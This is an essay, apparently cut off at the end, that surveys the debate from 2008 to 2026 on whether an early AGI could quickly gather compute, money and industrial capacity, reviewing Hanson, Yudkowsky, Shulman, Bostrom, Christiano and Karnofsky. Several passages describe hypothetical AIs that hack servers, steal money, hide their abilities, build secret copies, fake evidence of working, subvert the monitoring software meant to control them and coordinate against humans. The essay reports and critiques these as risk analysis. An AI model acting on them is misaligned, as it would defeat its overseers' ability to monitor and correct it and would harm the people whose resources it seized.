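# Could an early AGI quickly acquire compute, money and hardware on its own?

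## 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky on how one AI would get its resources

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled human, or better. The first AGI will probably own nothing at first. It will run on computers that belong to a company or a government, and those owners will decide how much compute (computing power, whether owned, rented, taken or assigned) it gets. Much of the worry about AGI depends on whether it could acquire compute, money and equipment of its own. While it is confined to its first machines, its reach is limited and its makers can switch it off. If it gathered these resources quickly, it might reach a point where nobody could switch it off.

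An early AGI could get resources in four ways. It could earn them by selling work and renting servers with the proceeds. It could take them by breaking into other people's computers or accounts. People could give them to it, as a developer does when moving a model to a larger cluster. Or it could build them by designing and running the factories that make chips, power plants and robots. A theft of server time would show that an AI can get some resources without permission, but not that it can compound them by quickly using each gain to get a larger one. Even an AI whose resources compound quickly might fall far short of outgrowing the rest of the world.

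Takeoff usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is local if it happens in one system or project that needs little from the rest of the economy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued that takeoff would probably be very fast and local, which he called a "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate's predictions, quotes a summary in which he gives the timescale as weeks or hours. He debated Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the authors' comments.

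Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help to improve one another. It keeps the improvements in-house and plans to continue until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor to believe this plan. The nearest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in 1968, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone who wouldn't bet on UberTool should bet on a small AI project with the same plan.

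### One windfall of compute

Yudkowsky gave several reasons, and the one about resources is in his post "Hard Takeoff". He imagines a half-sophisticated AGI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that the changes it has already planned will take another fifty years. So it looks for flaws in the code of operating systems, routers and other internet machinery, and takes over all the poorly defended computers it can reach. He doubts that this needs genius, because people find machine code painful to read, having no sense organ for it, but a program might read it easily.

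Yudkowsky also describes a legal way for the AI to get compute. It finds work that is in effectively unlimited demand and so profitable that half of its rented compute pays the rent for all of it. Each working server therefore earns twice its rent. Yudkowsky has the AI use the other half to improve itself, but it could instead put that half to paid work too and double its servers every billing period, as long as there were enough customers and spare servers. He assumes the demand exists and does not say what the work would be.

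Yudkowsky thought the benefit of extra compute would depend on the program's design. A crude enough program would gain very little, so he would not fear Cyc, a hand-built database of facts about the world, even on a computer the size of the Moon. Human evolution suggested to him that better designs gain more, since a brain about three times the size of a comparable primate's came with a very large gain in ability. For an AI somewhere in between, he gave an illustration in which ten thousand times the compute might make self-improvement ten times faster. That would shorten the fifty years to five, which is a big change but not runaway self-improvement.

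The runaway happens because every later improvement to the AI's code runs on ten thousand times as much hardware, so each one does more and is more likely to lead to others. Yudkowsky compares this to a pile of uranium. The physics of a single fission is the same in a larger pile, but each neutron has more uranium to travel through and a better chance of causing another fission. Physicists write *k* for the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is instead the average number of new improvements that each improvement causes, one improvement eventually leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … improvements, counting itself. The total is 2 if *k* is 0.5 and 10 if *k* is 0.9, and it has no limit once *k* reaches 1.

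A windfall that lifts *k* from 0.95 to 1.05 makes the total grow without limit, while one that lifts it from 0.5 to 0.6 only raises the total from 2 to 2.5. Yudkowsky thought that a self-improving AI would either fizzle or explode, because steady growth in between would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. He declined to do the calculation because he thought real development would be full of jumps and bottlenecks that no model could capture. "Hard Takeoff" therefore explains how one gain could push *k* above 1, but gives little reason to think that an actual AI would be near that threshold when the gain arrived.

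Yudkowsky did not believe that AI needed much hardware. His rough guess was that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps from 1996. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* counts this among his clearest errors, since the compute used in machine-learning runs doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020 and nearly every advance depended on it. If ability depends heavily on compute, an AI gains more by seizing a lot of it. But an AI in a basement would then have to rent cloud time, hack other people's processors or buy its own, and the review points out that all of these take time and are easier to notice than a better algorithm.

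### Shulman's emulated researchers

Hanson thought that human-level software might well come from whole-brain emulation instead. An emulation is a scan of a particular person's brain, detailed enough that a computer can run it and reproduce that person's behavior. In "Emulations Go Foom" he described a race between many firms to make one. The leader is perhaps a year ahead, trade secrets leak, and the revenue from selling emulated workers is too tempting to put off. Somebody gets very rich, and the whole world economy grows faster.

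Shulman's guest post, "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", starts from the point where running an emulated engineer costs less than hiring a human one. The project then no longer needs to recruit, because it can run its best engineer at high speed until she has learned whatever expertise the project lacks, then copy her as often as the hardware allows. Its limit becomes the supply of computers rather than experts.

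He put this into a small model. Let *s* be the stock of knowledge about emulation design, in researcher-years; *h* the amount of hardware; and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then knowledge grows at the rate

d*s*/d*t* = *h* · *e*(*s*),

where *e* depends on *s*, because better knowledge makes emulations cheaper to run. Shulman's point is that steady growth is a special case. Suppose *e* is proportional to *s*, say *e* = *cs*. Knowledge then doubles at regular intervals of ln 2/(*hc*), and ten times the hardware cuts a doubling time of one year to about five weeks. If *e* rises more slowly than *s*, each doubling takes longer than the last. If it rises faster, as *s*² does for instance, each doubling takes less time than the last and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date, though of course no real project would. Everything depends on the shape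 of *e*(*s*), about which there was no data in 2008. What the model does show is why a leader would want a great deal of hardware at once: *h* multiplies whatever *e* turns out to be.

The simplest way to get hardware would be for a national government to give the project a large share of the country's server farms, enough for many millions of copies. Shulman expected governments to seize the technology anyway if they learned of it. A private project that escaped their notice could sell music, games and books online through an existing company, without saying who had made them, or run telephone sex lines over the internet. It could also secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives, and demonstrate its technology by producing a complex original text moments after a request. They might lend server time in exchange for a promise of vast wealth, out of conviction, or under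 blackmail.

People do a good deal of the acquiring in this story. The project's backers can buy a company or appeal to a minister, and by far the largest contribution is a gift from the state to an institution. The story supports the claim that resources could compound quickly once human-level researchers run as software. It is less relevant to an AI acting on its own, and the only equipment in it is computers. Shulman went further in his comments on "Emulations Go Foom". He imagined emulations taking control of military robots, and a fully automated industry that might double in size in well under a week. He gave a fuller account of robots years later.

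Hanson first replied that Shulman had made a basic mistake in economics. Making emulations cheaply makes you rich, he said, but no better than other rich people at finding new ways to get richer. Yudkowsky objected that whoever has the cheapest emulated researchers gets the cheapest research. Hanson told him to review opportunity cost, the income you give up when you use a thing yourself. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $10 an hour to run and customers would pay $100. Each hour the project keeps for its own research loses it $100 in sales, the same amount a rival pays to rent an engineer for an hour. Yudkowsky answered that the leader buys wholesale while everyone else buys retail, and that the advantage compounds. Hanson said that if this were so, firms in general would gain by joining large cooperatives and buying from each other at cost, whereas conglomerates usually do better when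 they split up.

Shulman had a better answer, which was that the $100 exists only if the project is renting out its emulations. It has good reason not to, because selling them would probably give away the design. While only the project knows how to make emulations, its rivals have to hire humans, so its research budget buys much more per dollar than theirs. Miller pointed out that a promising rival could still raise all the money it wanted from investors. Shulman replied that this is true only where lenders trust the courts to make borrowers pay and a borrower can approach lenders without alerting the government. He added that if a firm used borrowed money to achieve a successful runaway, no court could make it repay, and its creditors would have to rely on its honor. Hanson's argument seems right once there is an open market in emulated labor, and Shulman's seems right for the period before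 that, which leaves the question of how long a project could keep its design secret.

### Can one project do without the world economy?

An AI that rents servers, however many, still depends on the people who make chips and generate electricity, as Yudkowsky granted in "Total Nano Domination". A firm that buys its chips cannot improve them, so its gains compound only through the work it does itself. He guessed that even the Soviet Union could not have taken over the world with a modern computer sent back to 1950, because computers rely on a supply chain of chip factories.

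Molecular nanotechnology would be different because a factory using it, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "swallows its own supply chain". The term covers proposed machines that build products, including copies of themselves, by placing atoms or molecules precisely. Yudkowsky cited a calculation by Robert Freitas that some self-copying machines could spread across the Earth in two days. He also noted that a machine might make 99 percent of itself and still need one expensive chip from outside, and that weapons would still have to be designed separately.

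Hanson thought this picture repeated an old mistake. In "Dreams of Autarky", most of which he had written in 1999, he argued that futurists keep imagining a self-sufficiency that real economies have been moving away from. They imagine self-sufficient space colonies, though such colonies would be easier to build under the sea or in Antarctica, and hardly anyone wants to build them there. They imagine a desktop factory, which would need automatic quality control, waste management and error recovery as well as control over atoms. They also imagine one small group whose sudden advance lets it take over everything, though advances in each part of the world depend on advances in all the others. He wrote that small isolated groups do get more capable over time, but small groups that trade also get more capable and stay far ahead.

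Yudkowsky noted that most computers do their own work on general-purpose processors, even though special-purpose chips are faster at many tasks and sending data costs almost nothing. He asked whether nanotechnology might develop the same way. Hanson said it might or might not, and that even full automation would not have to be local, since different groups could each automate one stage of production and ship parts to one another.

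In "Whither Manufacturing?" Hanson gave a reason for large plants. When a plant processes bulk materials, its output grows with the volume of its equipment, but the equipment's cost grows with its surface area, so cost rises roughly as the two-thirds power of output. A plant with a thousand times the capacity costs about a hundred times as much, or a tenth as much per ton. Transport costs, variety and speed of delivery favor smaller plants, and the balance differs from product to product. Hanson concluded only that no general law makes production more and more local.

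In the comments, Hanson argued that the less local manufacturing is, the harder it would be for a superintelligent AI to secretly build what it needs to take over the world. Yudkowsky thought that a moderately superhuman AI could find a bribe or a cover story for nearly anything. He said that most laboratories already ordered their proteins from outside suppliers, and that an AI could place such an order without raising any alarm. Hanson doubted that a handful of proteins ordered by mail would be enough. Yudkowsky asked why not, since ribosomes, which assemble proteins in cells, are fairly general molecular factories and can copy themselves.

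Without disputing the biology, Hanson pointed out how much intelligence the story assumes. A week-old AI that has done nothing in the outside world except order some proteins already knows how to turn them into a physically small industry more powerful than all the rest of the world's. This seems the right assumption to question. We know from living cells that molecular factories are possible and can copy themselves, but designing a new kind of industry based on them might require a long run of failed experiments, each of which would take time and materials and might attract attention. The technical side of that question came up again in the 2020s.

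"Wrapping Up", a few days later, considered the AI's owners and rivals. Hanson expected AI developers to carry insurance against the harm their systems might do, and to test for harm and slow down where they or their insurers feared it. He also expected information to leak between projects, and shared standards to make the leaks useful. On his reading, Yudkowsky's story requires an AI to go from unnoticed to unstoppable without a period when it is visible but still weak enough that "others might just nuke it". His main objection was still about locality. If AIs improve mostly by accumulating content, and developers can share content, then the whole AI sector might grow very quickly without any one project pulling far ahead. To do so, a lone project would need many deep insights in quick succession that nobody else had. Hanson thought even twenty insights that each doubled the system's power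 would be far too few, since together they would multiply it only about a million times.

### Counting the doublings

In "What Core Argument?", Hanson wrote that an AI would have to grow by over twenty orders of magnitude to go from unimportant to able to take over the world within about a week. He was measuring total capacity to do things, something like economic output. The world has roughly 10¹⁰ people, so a system that can overpower it must have about 10¹⁰ times the capacity of one human, and he supposed that the AI would start far below human level. He rounded the growth to sixty doublings. It is closer to 66, since 2⁶⁶ is about 10²⁰, and a week then allows about two and a half hours for each doubling.

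That last supposition accounts for half of the doublings. An AI that starts with the capacity of one person must grow by ten orders of magnitude, which takes 33 doublings, or one every five hours for a week. This is still far faster than any growth in economic history.

Yudkowsky replied that growth of twenty orders of magnitude in a week did not sound right to him either, except perhaps at the tail end, after the AI has nanotechnology. He expected people to spend some number of years pushing the AI up to a critical point, followed by growth of two to six orders of magnitude (7 to 20 doublings) before it reached nanotechnology, and then some more. The next day, in "What I Think, If Not Why", he added that his core argument did not require the foom to happen in a week and would still hold if it took two years.

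Two years makes a large difference to the calculation. Hanson himself guessed that after its next great speed-up, the world economy would double in somewhere between a week and a month.

| Growth | Time allowed | Doublings | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 orders of magnitude | one week | 66 | 2.5 hours |
| 10 orders, from one human's capacity | one week | 33 | 5 hours |
| 20 orders of magnitude | two years | 66 | 11 days |
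| 6 orders of magnitude | two years | 20 | 37 days |
| 2 orders of magnitude | two years | 7 | 110 days |

Even the full twenty orders of magnitude, spread over two years, would require a doubling only every eleven days, which is within the range Hanson expected for the whole economy. The comparison is loose, because Yudkowsky never said that his orders of magnitude measured economic output. Still, it suggests that they ultimately disagreed about whether one project could grow that fast while needing little from others, rather than about the speed itself. Hanson could believe in that pace only if suppliers, customers and competitors all sped up together.

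Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year of a two-year foom, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that they were still talking about a local foom, and that keeping a project secure for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of."

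## 2014 to 2023: From one superintelligence to many copies with money and robots

Two years of secrecy would help a project take over the world only if it pulled far enough ahead in that time. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other assets large enough to let an actor dominate the world completely. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, thought that whoever controlled the first superintelligence would probably have such an advantage.

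### What a head start is worth

The value of a head start depends on the speed of takeoff. Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart. The leader is 64 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every month, but only about 1.4 times as capable if it doubles every year. Bostrom found that for six technologies that mattered in the Cold War, including the fission bomb and the intercontinental missile, the second superpower trailed the first by one to 60 months. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, a rival that far behind probably won't have started its own takeoff when the leader finishes, but if it lasts decades, several projects will be going through it at the same time.

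A rival project can lose even if its own takeoff has already begun. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year. The AI takes nine months to reach the "crossover", after which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more months to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover.

He also gives a simple equation. Let *I* be the system's capability and *c* the steady effort that people put into improving it. After the crossover the system adds its own effort, and

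d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) · *I*.

Bostrom chose *c* so that people alone would double the system's capability every 18 months. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and capability reaches infinity in the equation at month 18. If two projects follow this curve six months apart, the leader is 26 percent ahead when it reaches the crossover and about 260 times ahead by the time it has grown a thousandfold. These results depend heavily on the final *I* in the equation, which represents the assumption that a system gets easier to improve as it gets more capable. Without it, growth after the crossover is only exponential and the ratio between the two projects levels off. Bostrom admitted that nobody knew much about how hard such a system would be to improve.

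He lists six skills that he calls superpowers, two of which are direct ways to get resources. The hacking superpower lets an AI exploit flaws in computer systems to take compute over the internet, steal money and escape confinement. An AI with the economic productivity superpower can earn enough from intellectual work to buy hardware, services and influence. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 8* (2014), written for an online reading group on the book, explains that a skill is a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. An AI that can break into a few thousand servers, or live off freelance programming, has neither superpower. It is therefore almost true by definition that an AI with these superpowers could take or buy what it needed, and the hard question is how it would get them.

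In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI first improves itself until it is strongly superintelligent, while still inside its project. It only then spreads over the internet for more hardware, gets money by legal or illegal means, and finds people or robots to act for it. In Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, the AI needed stolen compute to become that capable. Bostrom's order makes it easier to believe that the AI could gather resources, but by then it is no longer an early AGI. He also warned that the first human-level system might run on expensive supercomputers that nobody could cheaply scale up.

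### One project against everyone else

Hanson had expected secrets to leak from any leading project. Bostrom thought an AI would leak less than a company, because its parts would have no interests of their own and no rival could poach or bribe them. Hanson read Bostrom's book in 2014 and still couldn't see how one small project would innovate faster than everyone else combined.

Hanson argued that intelligence is just the name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which draws on many separate skills or pieces of software, which he called modules. A system that innovates well in all areas would need better versions of thousands of modules, far more than even a project as large as those behind nuclear bombs and rockets could produce. If better software makes it easier to write software, it does so for the project's rivals too. Hanson compared Bostrom's story to someone in the year 1000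 who hears that "industry" is coming and pictures a blacksmith forging one for himself and waving it in the town square until everybody bows.

Hanson later put the point in terms of "lumpiness", the extent to which progress comes in a few large jumps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that research on innovation supported his old view that progress mostly consists of many small steps, and that citations to academic papers are not lumpy in any field. He also thought that human-level AI was at least a century away. That forecast now looks wrong, but the evidence on innovation doesn't depend on it. Large language models have weakened his argument about modules, because one training run can improve a model at thousands of tasks together. They have weakened his argument about rivals less, since several companies have trained models of similar ability.

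In a guest note in Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The team would then be equivalent to about $10 trillion of ordinary spending, which he noted was still only a modest share of world output. A thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. By this measure, a 64-fold lead over the next-best project would fall far short of what a project would need to outcompete the world.

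A reader objected that the project could aim at a smaller target than the whole economy, such as all the armies of the northern hemisphere, or could eventually dominate the economy by stealing wealth faster than the economy grew. Christiano replied that this would require the AI to be better at theft than everyone else. He thought a very productive firm was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to steal the world's resources without serious consequences. On this view, being good at earning money could make an AI project more vulnerable.

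In 2023 Hanson added that companies watch a profitable AI closely and test it often, so he thought its owners were quite unlikely to miss a radical change in its abilities or goals. He said the AI's superintelligence can't explain why they would miss it, because the AI becomes superintelligent only after the early growth they are supposed to have missed. He put the probability of the whole foom scenario well below one percent.

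One answer to the claim that owners would surely notice is that an AI wouldn't have to be superintelligent to escape their attention. Developers often don't know what a new model can do until well after training, and ordinary software can hide serious faults for years. Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that much of the internet relied on, went unnoticed for about two years. An AI that wanted to keep its position would also have strong reason to keep pleasing customers, so the company's revenue would give no warning. However, a software flaw that doesn't change is easier to miss than a system that uses more and more compute.

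### Why a "slow" takeoff might leave less to take

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) changed the question from what happens after AGI arrives to what happens before. He predicted a slow takeoff, meaning that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now grows at roughly 3 percent a year and takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 percent a year.

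His first reason was that a worse AGI should come first, because a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one. His second was that a worse AGI would affect the world almost as much as a better one. He thought history supported this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

If he is right, a new AI will have to compete with many others. Yudkowsky's AI of 2008 could rent servers and sell work at a large profit because nothing else could do that work so cheaply. If weaker AIs had already been doing it for years, they would have lowered the price of the work and raised the price of servers, and defenders would have used them to find many of the easier security flaws. A new system that was 20 percent better might get 20 percent more out of each server, but it would have to outbid thousands of established users to rent one. Christiano remarked that even a crude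 precursor of AGI would almost certainly gain a decisive strategic advantage if someone introduced it into the world of 2018. It would not gain that advantage in the world that produced it, because rivals there would have similar systems.

Scott Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares even a "slow" takeoff to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but you still wouldn't want to try it. Tom Davidson, the researcher whose model Alexander describes, expected about three years between AIs that can do 20 percent of all jobs, weighted by economic value, and AIs that can do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. According to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

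Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) used historical cases to argue that a slow takeoff might still have a single winner. A few months later he found a serious flaw in one of his main arguments, and in his own review of the post he advised against including it in a collection of the year's best work.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a chat log, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay almost line by line. He expected economic growth to stay near 5 percent a year until the world abruptly ended. He argued that a predecessor with 95 percent of the technology could have less than 10 percent of the effect. For example, no earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, and no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin handled a tenth as many transactions. He also expected regulation to keep weaker AIs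 from showing up in growth statistics. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little when approval and production take most of the time.

Yudkowsky thought that secrecy had a threshold too. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to be caught, but one that could hide everything would act. In one scenario, a laboratory gets excited about a self-improving system and gives it ten times as much compute. The system then becomes general enough to understand that it should conceal its abilities, and it builds a hidden copy elsewhere on the internet that steals processors and runs its own experiments. He offered this only as an example of how smooth technical progress could have an abrupt result.

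Christiano answered the argument from self-improvement by saying that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Neither he nor Yudkowsky could settle the matter by analogy. But Yudkowsky's point about regulation seems weaker for money and compute than for cars and vaccines. Few rules stop an AI from writing code or renting servers, so weaker AIs should fill these markets first. A slow takeoff would then make it harder for a newcomer to get rich online, even if it didn't prevent a sudden advance in some other technology.

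### Three hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to show that the danger did not require a superintelligence. His *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) assumes an AI that can do anything a remote worker can, and estimates how many copies its makers could run on the compute used to train it.

He takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations for the training and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run one copy. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the number of copies that could run for a year is

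10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 317 million.

A cluster that took a year to train the AI could then run about 317 million copies of it at once. That is about 6 percent of the world's working-age population and over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. A cluster that finished training in four months could run three times as many copies.

Karnofsky adapted his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates AI's compute needs partly from comparisons with the brain. He assumes that running each copy takes about a tenth of the compute in the report's central estimate, and that training takes about ten times the compute the report expected to be available in 2036, the year he assumes. Raising the compute per copy tenfold or cutting the training compute tenfold gives 32 million copies, and doing both gives 3 million. He says the report's central assumptions would give more copies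 than his, because they imply a much larger training run at a later date. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2026 that a training cluster can run millions of instances of a model, which is closer to the bottom of this range. Even 3 million skilled workers who can work around the clock would be many times the staff of any AI company.

The copies would earn money as programmers, scientists and traders, and spend it on hardware for more copies. They would also research how to run each copy with less compute. Karnofsky thought this could lead quickly to billions of copies and an economy as large as the human one. But a few hundred million new workers would lower their own wages. Hanson has argued that because AIs are so easy to copy, competition would push their pay down to about the cost of running them. That would leave little to reinvest, though a project that was the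 only one with such workers could charge more for a while.

People could still switch off the servers, so the copies would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they can safely run computers and factories. They might persuade or threaten people into renting it for them, which would make it look like an ordinary business. Or they might stay on their developer's machines and fake evidence that they were doing their jobs. If people had instead kept AI scarce, one AI that broke into enough servers to copy itself could multiply with little competition. Karnofsky borrows Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks" to describe this situation. Widespread use of weaker AIs would leave less for such an AI to exploit, as Christiano expected, but would also give a hostile population of AIs far more resources to use.

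The copies' numbers would give them power only if they acted together. Grace had pointed out in 2014 that all the instances of an AI might be more capable than humanity put together and still have no strategic advantage, because different people would control them, as usually happens with a technology. Karnofsky's essay explicitly assumes that the AIs coordinate against humans. The threat is serious if they do, but the estimate of 300 million copies gives no reason to believe that assumption. The estimate also describes how many copies the owner of the training cluster could run, and an AI that escaped with a little stolen money would have to start with far fewer.

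Large numbers may not be necessary, either. Readers of Grace's post discussed Cortés and Pizarro, who each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Others objected that disease and many local allies had helped the conquerors. Kokotajlo answered that an AGI could have allies too, and might win a war between human factions while appearing only to advise one of them.

### From AI research to robot factories

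Shulman gave the fullest account of how AIs could get from software to physical power in two interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023) begins with AI research. Over one long period, Shulman says, computing per dollar improved about a millionfold while the research effort behind it grew only 18-fold. That is twenty doublings of output for about four doublings of effort. If the researchers are AIs, doubling the computing power doubles the number of researchers, a much larger increase than the next doubling requires.

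Shulman expects software to lead, because a better program improves every chip that is already running, while a better chip design takes months to produce and improves only new chips. Software progress was then doubling what a given amount of compute could do about every eight months, and he thought AI help might cut this to four months by the time AIs were broadly as able as people. Each doubling would need perhaps 25 to 35 percent more work than the last. If the increase is 30 percent, AIs do all the work, and their effective number doubles each time, each doubling takes 0.65 times as long as the one before. Starting from four months, ten doublings take about eleven months and multiply what the same hardware can do by about a thousand. He expects progress to slow as software nears its limits, or sooner if it is held back by some other input that nothing else can replace.

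An advanced AI chip cost tens of thousands of dollars, and Shulman supposes that it could do work for which skilled people earn $100 an hour. At that rate, a $30,000 chip working nonstop would earn its price in under two weeks, before electricity and other costs. This argument adds figures to Yudkowsky's example of a server that earns more than its rent, and the same doubt about wages applies once millions of chips are doing the work.

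At first, there would be too few robots for physical work, since the industry made only hundreds of thousands a year. But there are billions of people, and an AI could guide an untrained worker through a smartphone and headset. Shulman guesses that hand movements are about 10 percent of work in today's economy, so people who lose office jobs could greatly expand the supply of manual labor. These workers would convert car factories to make robots, as American industry converted to making weapons in the Second World War, though that conversion took several years.

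The car industry makes over 60 million vehicles a year, and Shulman says the same mass of machinery would be enough for a billion human-sized robots. That is about right, since at a ton and a half per car it comes to roughly 90 kilograms per robot. Paying for them would be harder, because the industry's revenue of about $2 trillion comes to only $2,000 per robot, when a good industrial robot cost around $50,000. Shulman expects mass production, better designs and the removal of most wages to cut the cost tenfold or more, perhaps to $5,000. A billion robots would then still cost two and a half times what the world spends on cars, which is possible only if the rest of the economy has already grown a lot or has moved spending from other things.

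Once there are enough robots, they build more factories and more robots. A company normally spreads the cost of a factory over about ten years. If the whole industry is to double in one year, the factory must do most of its useful work in that year, which raises the capital cost of each robot about tenfold. Shulman thinks the other savings could cancel this out. He estimates a doubling time of less than a year at first, and later of months, assuming only known kinds of robots. Economists have objected to growth of this kind, and these last steps are much more speculative than the estimate of a chip's payback time.

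Shulman expects a very large company or a group of companies, with a good deal of government interest, to run the project, rather than a self-sufficient team in a basement. He expects it to use a large part of the world's compute and then much of its industry. Hanson's argument that one system depends on the world economy is no objection to this scenario, because the world economy is doing the building, but the scenario does raise the question of who controls what it builds.

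In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), Shulman puts cyberattack before physical action because the means of training, monitoring and restricting an AI are all software. An AI would have to get past these controls before it could openly seize territory or weapons, so the decisive failure would come when it took over the computers meant to control it. Digital action also requires knowledge, which such an AI has plenty of, rather than a large stock of equipment. Its owners might see nothing wrong, because the reports reassuring them would come from the same computers.

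Stealing money is a simple example of what an AI could do digitally, and Shulman noted that North Korea already steals from around the world for revenue. Patel objected that the financial system is full of delays and identity checks. Shulman answered that tens of billions of stolen dollars would not build a national-scale army, but that an AI could use the money to hire people over the internet. The AIs might do better to wait, because giant server farms are few and easy to find, and open rebellion would be risky while people could still destroy them. If the AIs kept cooperating, people would supply the chips, factories and robots. A takeover could then consist of a largely automated military disobeying an order.

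Governments would have to authorize that military first, and Shulman thinks rivalry could lead them to do it. A country a year or two ahead could delay building robot armies until it trusted the AIs that would run them. If its rivals were close behind, it might decide it could not wait.

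## 2022 to 2026: Nanotechnology, factories, chips and energy as limits on growth

Shulman's robots would come out of car factories, which are in known locations and have owners who could refuse to convert them. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could do without such factories. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and repeated the claim in 2022 in its *AGI ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster. He wrote that a capable enough system with some channel to the outside world could easily "bootstrap to overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". His example is still the mail-order protein story from 2008, but it now ends with machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air.

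If this worked, the AI would no longer need the world economy, which would remove Hanson's main objection. Yudkowsky offers the story as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do and expects a real one to find something better. A flaw in the example therefore doesn't refute the general claim, which makes the claim hard to test.

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites algae as proof that tiny solar-powered factories can copy themselves. But algae mostly make more algae, and Yudkowsky's scenario requires the AI to design a factory that builds whatever the AI specifies.

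### How much can an AI design without experiments?

Critics used to ask Yudkowsky how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold without a planet-sized computer. He says he has heard this less since AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts proteins' shapes. But AlphaFold 2 learned from more than a hundred thousand structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. No such collection exists for artificial molecular machines, because nobody has built them.

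Yudkowsky accepts part of this point. He says in the MIRI essay that an AI couldn't learn to build nanotechnology by failing at it a million times, since the failures would cost too much. It would have to apply abilities learned on other problems, and nobody knows how much those would help.

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal traced Yudkowsky's "diamondoid bacteria" to a research topic called diamondoid mechanosynthesis, which means building diamond-like structures by mechanically moving molecules into place. This research grew out of Eric Drexler's work, including a 1991 thesis that imagined factory belts, gears and manipulators shrunk to the scale of molecules. More than thirty years later, nobody had built a working machine this way.

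One reason is that the most accurate calculations of chemical reactions become impractically slow as the number of atoms grows. Chemists use faster approximations and correct them against experiments, so they would still need a laboratory even with a larger computer. titotal doubted that an AGI could invent the technology quickly, but stressed that this was a study of one proposed method, not a refutation of AI risk. A machine made of proteins would face different problems. Open Philanthropy looked at the broader idea of building things atom by atom and found little consensus about whether it was feasible or how anyone would develop it.

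Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a more general objection to an early version of the mail-order story. His *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, uses that word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that nobody could discover how cells age by reading every published paper, because the necessary data don't exist yet, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. Simulations would help, but someone would have to check them against real cells, which grow at their own speed. He repeated the argument in 2017 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*.

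Kelly chose examples in which a single experiment can take years. A test of a new molecule might take hours, and a rich AI could run thousands of tests side by side, but it would have to wait for earlier results before running tests that depend on them. If a design needs 200 successive rounds of testing, it will take under seven months at a day per round, but nearly four years at a week per round. A smarter designer would learn more from each round and need fewer of them.

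Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence would need time for physical tests, but they expect the delay not to hinder it much. They don't say how many rounds of tests it would need, and neither does Kelly, who told his readers that they could relax. His argument gives reason to expect a delay, but a delay of months or years is reassuring only if someone notices the laboratory work in that time.

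Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, extended the argument from laboratories to the whole economy in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". In their account, a new ability has large effects only after companies turn it into products and other organizations rearrange their work around them, which happens at the pace of people and institutions. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a later talk from AI as Normal Technology, compares AI to the industrial revolution and defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity".

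An AI that ran its own company could avoid some of these delays, because it wouldn't have to persuade a hospital or a bank to reorganize. But it would still need suppliers, permits and customers, and these would matter more as it moved from software to factories.

### What unlimited intelligence would add

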